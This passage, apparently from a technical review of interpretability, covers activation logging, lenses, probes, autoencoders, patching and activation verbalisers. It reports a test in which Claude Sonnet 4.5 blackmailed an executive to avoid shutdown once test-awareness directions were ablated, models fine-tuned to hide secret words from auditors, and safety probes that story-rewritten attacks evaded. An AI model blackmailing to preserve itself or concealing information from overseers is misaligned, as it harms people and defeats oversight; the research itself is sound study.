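The hard part was moving the vectors off the GPU without making the model wait. The forward pass only copies each batch of vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and adds a short record of their location and origin to a queue. A second process waits until the copy is complete, then moves the vectors to the computer's main memory. A third process sorts them, compresses them and writes them to disk. The three can run at different speeds, so a slow disk doesn't immediately hold up the model.

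### Matching vectors to tokens

The third process has to sort the vectors because fast serving programs put tokens from many requests into a single table, with one row per token, and build a new table for every pass. They also split long prompts into chunks and process them over several passes.

Suppose one pass contains three requests. The team problem has a 40-token prompt, the model has already processed 44 tokens of it and its answer, and one more is due. A second request has a 600-token prompt, of which the program processed 512 tokens in the previous pass. A third, with a 30-token prompt, has just arrived. Counting from zero, the table looks like this:

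| Rows | Request | Positions in that request's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Team problem | 44, the fifth token of the answer |
| 1–88 | Second | 512–599 |
| 89–118 | Third | 0–29 |

If the team problem ends here, row 0 of the next pass will belong to another request. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) gives the rule for recovering the positions. The software goes through the requests in row order. For each row, it adds the row's place within its request's block to the number of tokens already processed for that request. A position at or beyond the prompt length belongs to the answer. Goodfire does essentially the same thing afterward, and labels each piece with its sequence, token offset and chunk so that later programs can rejoin the chunks.

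Each layer of a large model is also spread over several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a block's output, and the parts are added together before the next block. A hook that runs before this addition gets a partial vector, while one that runs afterwards on every GPU saves duplicate copies. Goodfire records the residual stream after the addition that follows the MLP block, when the vector is complete. Yu and colleagues instead save each GPU's part with a label identifying it, and leave users to combine the parts.

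A serving program may also reuse cached results when two prompts begin with the same system prompt. A hook then records nothing for those shared tokens in the second prompt, because the network doesn't process them again.

### Open tools

PyTorch hooks on a model loaded with Hugging Face's Transformers library are the simplest way to log activations, but they are slow. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a vLLM add-on of the same name, reports a test with 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations at every token. The add-on was 8 times faster than Transformers, 45 times faster than the older research library TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without logging. It was also 11 times faster than the then-current version of nnsight for vLLM, but the add-on's developers found that a forthcoming version of nnsight matched it on one GPU. They ran the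 test on the cluster for which they had tuned the add-on.

The slowdown from logging depends on both the tool and the number of hooks. With seven hooks per layer, Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for their own DMI-Lib, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks. When they switched on all 325 hooks in a prefill-only run, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to 575% to 726% because the connection between the GPU and main memory couldn't carry the data fast enough.

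They also found an early version of vLLM Hook, an add-on from IBM, too slow for live use. That result is out of date, because version 1 keeps the CUDA graphs and, according to its developers, slows generation only slightly (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). vLLM also has a built-in function for this, documented in its *Hidden State Extraction*. The newest general tool is interp-engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that it has more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on a large DeepSeek model.

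| Tool | What it can save | Reason to choose it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with hooks | Output of any module | Simple, and useful as a reference | Slow |
| nnsight | Any internal value, including gradients | Remote access to models too large to host | Slower than DMI-Lib in its developers' tests |
| vLLM's built-in function | Residual stream at chosen layers | Stores token IDs with the vectors | Requires chunking to be off; saves only the prompt by default |
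| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Runs trillion-parameter models across several machines | Other quantities need extra code |
| DMI-Lib | Most quantities | Low overhead | Slows sharply with too many hooks |
| vLLM Hook 1 | Residual stream, queries, keys | Works while serving users | Fewer quantities than DMI-Lib |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points | Same names across model families | First version, from August 2026 |
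| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | A probe can stop a response | Its standard logs store summaries, not vectors |

For a small model, Transformers or nnsight is usually enough. For residual streams from a large model, vLLM's own function is the obvious first choice if the texts already exist, because you can replay them by feeding them in as prompts.

### Faults and their symptoms

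A faulty log rarely causes an error message. The numbers look like activations, and a probe will train on them.

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Positions off by one | The vector filed under the equals sign comes from the "7" after it, so a probe "predicts" the 7 almost perfectly |
| Padding logged as content | More vectors than tokens; many near-identical vectors; averages that change with the other texts in the batch |
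| Partial vectors from one GPU | Vectors too short, or of the right length but with values that change with the number of GPUs |
| MLP output in place of the residual stream | Large disagreement with Transformers at the same layer |
| Tokens skipped because of caching | Fewer vectors than tokens, with the gap at the start of the prompt |
| No link from vector to prompt | Nothing unusual in the numbers; if the labels are shuffled, probes stay at chance even on easy properties |

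The fourth fault is easy to introduce in vLLM, whose Llama layers return two tensors. The residual stream is their sum, but a simple hook would take only the first, which is the MLP output. Khatri guards against this by running the same prompt through Transformers and vLLM in FP32 and requiring the vectors to agree to within 0.1% at every token. The wrong tensor gives an error of around 100%. This test is worth running on any new logging setup, including one built on a published tool. When Lin compared interp-engine with other tools on more than 50 models, several of the others produced wrong outputs.

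A quick check for shifted positions is to apply the model's final normalisation and output layer to the last layer's vectors. In a greedy trace, the top-ranked token at each position should nearly always be the next token in the text. If the top-ranked token is instead the current token or the one after next, the positions are shifted.

A missing link to the prompt can't be repaired later, so from the start each file needs to include the token IDs, a prompt identifier, the layer and quantity, the position of every vector, and where the prompt ends. Lorup also recorded digital fingerprints of the weights, configuration and tokeniser, the versions of all the software, the GPU model, the attention routine and the batch size. This information takes up almost no space, since a token ID takes four bytes and the activations for the same token take 262,144.

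## Reading activations with lenses and probes

Lenses and probes are the two most common ways to read a logged activation. A lens turns the activation vector into a ranked list of tokens, and a probe turns it into a score for one property that the researcher chose beforehand. Neither can show that the model uses this information. To test that, the researcher has to change the activation and observe how the output changes.

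### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens puts an activation h from an earlier layer through the model's final rescaling and its unembedding matrix, W_U:

softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the rescaling. Suppose that at the equals sign in "3 + 4 =" this gives a score of 6 to "7", 3 to "8", 2 to "9", and very low scores to everything else. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, so "7" gets 403 / (403 + 20 + 7), or about 94%.

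The logit lens needs no training, but it can miss information that an earlier layer stores in different directions from the last layer. In a residual stream with only two dimensions, for example, the output layer might score "7" by the second number, while layer 10 stores a 7 in the first number and later layers copy it to the second. If the activation at layer 10 is (3, 0), the logit lens gives "7" a score of 0, even though layer 10 has stored the 7 and the model will soon output it.

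The tuned lens adds a learned map for each layer l, made up of a matrix A_l and a fixed vector b_l:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l)).

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for changes in directions between layers, but it also trains the lens to predict the output early in any way that reduces the error. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a question that the model could answer only by first identifying Mars. The tuned lens ranked the answer, "red", first from about 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its lists. In the first third of the layers, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_l, which doesn't depend on the input. The tuned lens is therefore well suited to predicting the next token but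 poor at finding intermediate results.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is the readout that produced "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five. The Anthropic researchers replaced the learned map with a measured one:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

If one number in the activation at layer l and position t changes slightly, the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position t′ change slightly too. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. J_l is the average of such tables over positions and prompts:

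J_l = E[∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(l,t)], with t′ ≥ t.

In the two-dimensional example, the later layers keep the first number and add it to the second, so the rows of J are (1, 0) and (1, 1). J turns (3, 0) into (3, 3), and "7" now gets a score of 3. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves the vector unchanged.

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the table. One backward pass gives the effect of every layer on one dimension of the final vector, so a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 passes per prompt. The researchers used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, but the method outperformed both other lenses with as few as ten. After the matrices are computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

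Averaging makes readings comparable across prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that prompt. In the team problem, a representation of 7 raises the probability of "21" because the text goes on to triple it. In a question about the calendar, it might raise the probability of "week". Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts largely removes these specific effects and leaves the tendency to output "7" at some point. The same matrix then serves every prompt, and a high rank for "7" means the same thing in each. The readings are less precise, though, because an average over typical texts may describe an unusual one badly.

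The lens showed intermediate results that the models never wrote. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" in the lower layers to "nine" and then "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 became the top token first, followed by 42 about 8% of the network's depth later and 49 only in the final layers.

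On six sets of prompts with a known, unwritten intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered more of the concepts than either of the other two methods. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for arithmetic with several operations. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is unsurprising because it was not trained to do so.

Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers do not know whether the averaging hides content that the model could put into words or whether those layers contain none. In the last few layers, the readings turn into predictions of the next token. Each vector belongs to one token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". A variant built from the average activation before each of about 12,700 common words can find longer words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps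 ahead to the answer. A list of tokens also has no grammar, so a list containing 3, 4 and 7 does not show which of them is the sum.

Most of this evidence comes from large Claude models. The researchers say they don't know how the findings change with model size, so they may not hold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### Linear and attention probes

Apart from rescaling, the score that the Jacobian lens gives a token is the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector. A linear probe works in the same way, except that the researcher obtains the vector w from labelled examples:

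p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest, usually after the researcher has put the dimensions on a common scale. A probe can detect things that no single token names, such as whether a calculation is right. But it reports only the property in its labels, and it says nothing about anything the researcher did not think to look for.

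Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that such a simple rule works because the network's architecture requires it. The output layer and the part of attention that moves content between positions read the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so whatever passes through them must lie along directions that stay the same from one context to another. The theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature in question, so researchers can't use it to find out which features are linearly recoverable.

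In one experiment, researchers trained a small network with a nonlinear output layer to divide numbers modulo 97. The output layer got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In other training runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe worked. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

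A probe for a whole trace also has to combine many tokens. The simplest way is to average their scores. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead. With a single "head", its score is

Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k).

The learned vector q determines the weight of token j, and v determines what the token contributes. Larger attention probes add up the outputs of several heads, each with its own q and v, and may first pass the activations through a small network.

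### Google's probes for Gemini

Probes that use averaging or attention can fail badly on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied the probes to the user's prompt, not the model's reasoning, but probes on long reasoning traces have the same difficulty.

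For the long tests, the researchers surrounded a short request with whole repositories of code. The harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for code alone. Using the highest score instead of the average detects the request but causes false alarms. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidentally high score, and the chances are independent, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length will contain at least one such token.

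As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which reduces the influence of any one odd token. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models rewrite and test programs, to search for probe designs.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Overall weighted error |
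|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token per head | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

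In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes raise no false alarms on long inputs and miss nearly nine in ten attacks, although the paper's text describes the problem as too many false alarms. Training on long inputs also fixes the missed attacks, but at 22 times the training cost.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the selected probe did slightly worse than Flash, although the uncertainty is wide. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. A system that used the probe and sent only the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Flash had a lower error than either alone, again with wide uncertainty. Neither method was robust to attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google has since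 deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

### Probing whether an intermediate answer is right

Probes can also be applied to the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces from six open reasoning models wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict that mark from the last layer's activation at the chunk's last token. The probe could have one hidden layer, but in many cases a linear probe was good enough.

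The main measure of success was AUC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AUC was 0.82 on school arithmetic, 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The last figure is below the paper's stated minimum of 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter model, AUC exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, but that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems.

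Plain accuracy is less impressive. On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe peaked at 79%, but about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so labeling every answer "right" would have done nearly as well. AUC is the fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on how common right answers are.

The probes transferred well between sets of mathematics problems of similar difficulty, but AUC fell to 0.56, close to guessing, when a probe trained on school arithmetic was tested on logic puzzles. Oddly, a probe trained on logic puzzles did better on mathematics (AUC 0.74 to 0.81) than on logic puzzles, though its predicted probabilities on mathematics were far off.

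Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning early. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter model at the first answer with a probe score above 0.9, it kept its accuracy of 88.6% on competition mathematics and used 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to exploit it. The claim about encoding is well supported for mathematics, but the experiment doesn't establish that models fail to use the information. It shows only that the model went on writing after an outside classifier could have stopped it. The model may well use the signal for something else, or may keep checking because its training rewarded checking.

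### Controls for a probe

A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can perfectly fit any assignment of two labels to 1,000 activations, barring exact linear dependencies among them, so a high score on the training data is not evidence that the probe will work on new examples. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on activations from prompts it was not trained on. Holding out individual activations is not enough, because two steps of one solution share a question, much of their wording and often the same label.

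Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for their training, validation and test sets, and drew the test sets from different sources. Zhang and colleagues split their chunks at random into training and validation sets, so chunks from one problem could appear in both, but they ran the final tests on separate problems. Even when the test problems are separate, a probe may score well by detecting which questions are easy, which is a reason to also compare steps within a question.

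Researchers can check for a leak between the training and test sets by shuffling the labels and training the same kind of probe, which should then perform at chance. Suppose that all seven sentences of a solution carry the label "final answer right". Shuffling sentence by sentence gives them a mix of labels, so the probe will fall to chance even if the same solution is in both sets. It is better to shuffle the labels by whole question, before dividing the data, so that the seven sentences still share a label. A probe that has merely memorised the question will then score above chance and expose the leak.

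A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels from the words alone. It can use word counts, a sentence embedding or another language model prompted for the task. This control would be particularly informative for a correctness probe, because a phrase like "that seems too large" is a strong hint about correctness even without activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the study has not shown that the activations reveal anything beyond the text. The probe may still be useful, as in Google's case, because it takes little compute to run.

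### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, and lenses need a word in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that converts an activation h into a longer list of numbers f, its features, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i |f_i|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises every active feature, so most features are zero for any given token. With luck, each of the remaining ones corresponds to something recognisable.

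Someone still has to find out what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them. Training is also expensive, as Goodfire's run showed. Saurez and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear probes at detecting a property chosen in advance. They are suited to searching for features that nobody has thought to label. But they never rebuild the activation exactly, and this method cannot detect anything in the part they leave out.

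### Why a readable property may go unused

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that layer 10 stores the 7 in both dimensions but the later layers read only the first. A probe on the second dimension will find the 7 every time, but changing that dimension will have no effect on the answer.

Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages of Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens ranked "Spanish" near the top of its list in both tasks, but only the question about the author depended on it.

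Conversely, a quantity missing from the lens output may still be present in the model. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, yet no character count appeared in the lens. When asked how long the line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions.

How well a direction separates examples is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer. For questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the Anthropic researchers obtained a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They split it into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when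 the researchers held the lens part fixed.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a direction. If v has length 1, the changed activation is

h′ = h − (v·h) v.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects the output by ablating it and checking whether the output changes. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Without intervention, it said the scenario was a test in 71% of its responses and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers ablated the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, it called the scenario a test in 3% of its responses and attempted blackmail 13 times. It still refused in the great majority of cases, so suspicion of a test was at most one of its reasons for refusing.

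Any disturbance to the activations can change the output, so researchers need to compare an ablation's effect with that of equally large changes in unrelated directions. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run at the same layer and a matching position. To transfer a single direction from run A to run B, the formula is

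h′ = h_B + (v·(h_A − h_B)) v.

Patching has an advantage over ablation because it lets researchers predict a particular new answer, which random damage would hardly ever produce. Anthropic's swaps are similar, and exchange the strengths of two lens vectors within one activation. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

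Steering adds a direction that may not have been there:

h′ = h + αv.

In one steering experiment, researchers added the vector for "lightning" while Claude read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. Claude reported lightning only at the point in its reply where it named the thought. Steering shows that adding a direction is enough to produce an effect, but not that the model relied on that direction in the original run. A large steering coefficient α can also push the activation far outside its normal range.

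### A worked case: patching Pythia's features

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein combined sparse autoencoders with patching to test whether chain-of-thought prompts change what a model computes. They gave school arithmetic problems from GSM8K to two open Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They presented each problem once alone and once after three worked examples with written steps.

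They took the activation after layer 2 at the last token of each prompt and trained a separate autoencoder for each model and type of prompt. Then they replaced K features in the plain run with their values from the worked-example run, turned the result back into an activation, and let the remaining layers finish. The measure was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer).

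In the larger model, patching the features that differed most between the runs usually made the correct answer more probable. In one set-up, patching just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies its probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. The small model showed no reliable gain and often got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

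Their own control casts doubt on this. In the larger model, K features picked at random often worked better than the K that differed most; in one example, confidence rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. That is possible, but the smaller of the two dictionaries for this model has 4 × 2,560 = 10,240 features, most of them presumably zero in both runs. Replacing twenty features drawn at random from all of them would mostly swap zeros for zeros.

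A more mundane explanation is that the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activation changes the output by itself. If the baseline run kept its original activation, even a patch that swapped no features would show an effect. Decoding the plain run's own features without swapping any would test this. The swap also makes sense only if the same autoencoder processed both runs. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 17 in one has no particular relation to feature 17 in another.

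The position also matters because, at the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any reasoning. Any difference in activations there comes from having read three worked examples, and it could reflect the expected answer format as easily as a method of solving the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their patches do not follow the reasoning process. The experiment may show that worked examples leave a useful trace in an early layer, but it can't show that written steps describe how the model reached its answer.

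### What would count as holding the 7

If a lens ranks "7" first at the equals sign in "3 + 4 =", that shows little more than that the model is about to write 7. A better test is to ask the model for only the final number of a longer calculation. The next token is then 21, so a 7 in the middle layers would be an intermediate result, like the 21 and 42 that Claude never wrote.

The reading should also change when the sum does. If the team recruits 5 instead of 4, "8" should replace "7". If the text mentions 3 members and 4 chairs, with no reason to add them, "7" should not appear. These checks guard against a lens that ranks "7" highly only because it is a common digit or close to the numbers in the question.

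We still don't know whether the model uses it. Swapping the lens vectors for "7" and "8" would be the obvious test, but a failure would prove little. When the Anthropic researchers swapped number words in simple questions, none of 48 trials at normal strength gave the matching answer, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. Swapping character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did work, so the failure doesn't apply to all numbers. Either the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or it represents them along directions that differ from the lens vectors.

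Patching avoids this problem because it does not require knowing the direction. For a donor run, the researcher can use the same problem with a team of 2 that recruits 6, which makes 8. They copy the activation at the end of the sentence about the first round from this run into the original one. The new answer indicates what information the activation contained.

| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
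|---|---|
| 24 | The sum 8 replaced the 7, and the model tripled it |
| 27 | Only the 6 came across: 3 + 6 = 9, then tripled |
| 18 | Only the 2 came across: 2 + 4 = 6, then tripled |
| 22 | The 8 came across, but the model had already worked out the 14 new members |
| 21 | The model did not use this activation, or had another copy of what it needed |

A result of 24 would be good evidence that the model held the 7 there and used it, provided that the effect recurs with other numbers. Another useful test uses a donor in which a team of 2 recruits 5. The sum is also 7, so a vector that carries the sum should leave the answer at 21, while one that carries a copied digit should change it to 24 or 18.

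## Translating activations into sentences

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe activations in sentences, so unlike a lens, it can express that 7 is the size of the team after one round. Some learn by answering questions about activations whose content researchers already know. Others learn by writing descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation.

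### Learning from questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave a model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question, so that they would know what its activations contained. They saved the activations and had another language model write questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as how the assistant will speak. They then fine-tuned a copy of the first model to answer these questions correctly when given the activations.

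If the verbaliser, a copy of the model, received the instruction's activations, it could read the word "pirate" from its embedding. Pan and colleagues therefore often gave it only the activations from the question that followed, which still contain traces of the instruction because attention copies information forward. In one test, the model played a famous person under a hidden system prompt. Using only activations from the user's messages, the verbaliser was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying the person, although GPT-4 had the text of the whole conversation.

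Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v. At that position, they rescale v to the length of the oracle's own early activation h and add it:

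h′ = h + |h| v / |v|.

This lets one oracle take vectors of very different lengths, such as those from different layers.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to keep a secret, such as a word that the model hints at but never writes. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, and the prompts did not contain the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations. For models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%, but a method that used only prompts did better than either. The researchers warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little evidence.

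### Separating the model's knowledge from the verbaliser's

Suppose a researcher gives an oracle the activation at the equals sign in "3 + 4 =" and asks for the total. The oracle may answer 7 because the model had already computed it, or because the activation contains only the 3 and the 4 and the oracle adds them itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which the oracle then infers on its own.

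Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that common benchmarks can't tell these cases apart. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA verbaliser for an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 64%. The same Llama also averaged 64% when given the text and the question but no activations. With a Ministral model, the text alone did better, at 68% against the verbaliser's 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a network to recover the input text from the activations, and a model that answered from the recovered text did about as well as the verbaliser on most of the six sets.

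The secret-word test is better evidence because the word can't be worked out from the prompt. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name. Their oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. Verbalisers can therefore extract some information from activations that is not in the text, but not very reliably. Any description a reader could have guessed from the prompt needs a text-only baseline, just as a probe does.

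### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on a suspect model's own activations did worse on that model than an oracle trained on the original model, though an auditor might expect them to do better. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained one oracle on the original model and others on the copies, and asked each oracle for the hidden word.

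| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that were trained only on the guessing game and gave hints freely. Every oracle did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, and the differences were smaller.

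The oracle has trouble reporting specifically the word it was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The information did reach the oracle, since a linear probe on one of its late layers identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, although such a probe may partly detect which copy the activation came from. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word.

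A possible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a signal present in every training example, because that signal never helps it choose between answers. The experiment covers only one base model and five words. Still, if an oracle trained on a suspect model finds nothing, it is worth also querying one trained on the original model.

### Learning by reconstruction

A question also gives the oracle a cue. If a researcher asks whether the model takes the user to be Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible "yes" without much help from the activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Anthropic researchers introduced them in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA is like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the features. It works in four steps:

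1. The researcher takes an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and divides it by its length, so that |h| = 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer h came from, processes z and predicts a vector ĥ.
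4. The loss is the squared error, |h − ĥ|².

Scaling vectors to unit length makes training more stable, because a few unusually long vectors could otherwise dominate the error. It also discards their original lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the description can't show that the second was twice as long.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

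FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that did no better than always predicting the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gives a mean error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of an embedding writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

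Reinforcement learning then improves both parts. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each gets a reward of −|h − ĥ|². The update makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step towards the true activations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it had after the warm start, because nothing else in the loss requires readable text. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

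### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without being true. Zhang and Turner (2026) provide evidence for this in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They trained two NLAs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with a normal warm start and the other with deliberately false summaries written by Claude. The two reached similar FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68, but a Claude judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The first had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made it less truthful.

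One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about that token. These results show that FVE can't be used to check whether a description is true. Zhang and Turner used a small model and little training data, so their results don't show that larger NLAs are equally unreliable.

The reward also misses some true information. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2h·ĥ. Given a description z, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach is

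2 − 2|μ(z)|,

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that z could describe. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate the problem with four equally likely activations that point in four directions, which we can call north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description earns nothing.

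An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, a description that resolves the ambiguity now earns a reward.

### Evidence from edits, audits and test awareness

Researchers can edit a description to test whether its content affects the model's output. After Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

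The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may have promoted that word without changing a plan. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the smaller Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at a better-chosen layer.

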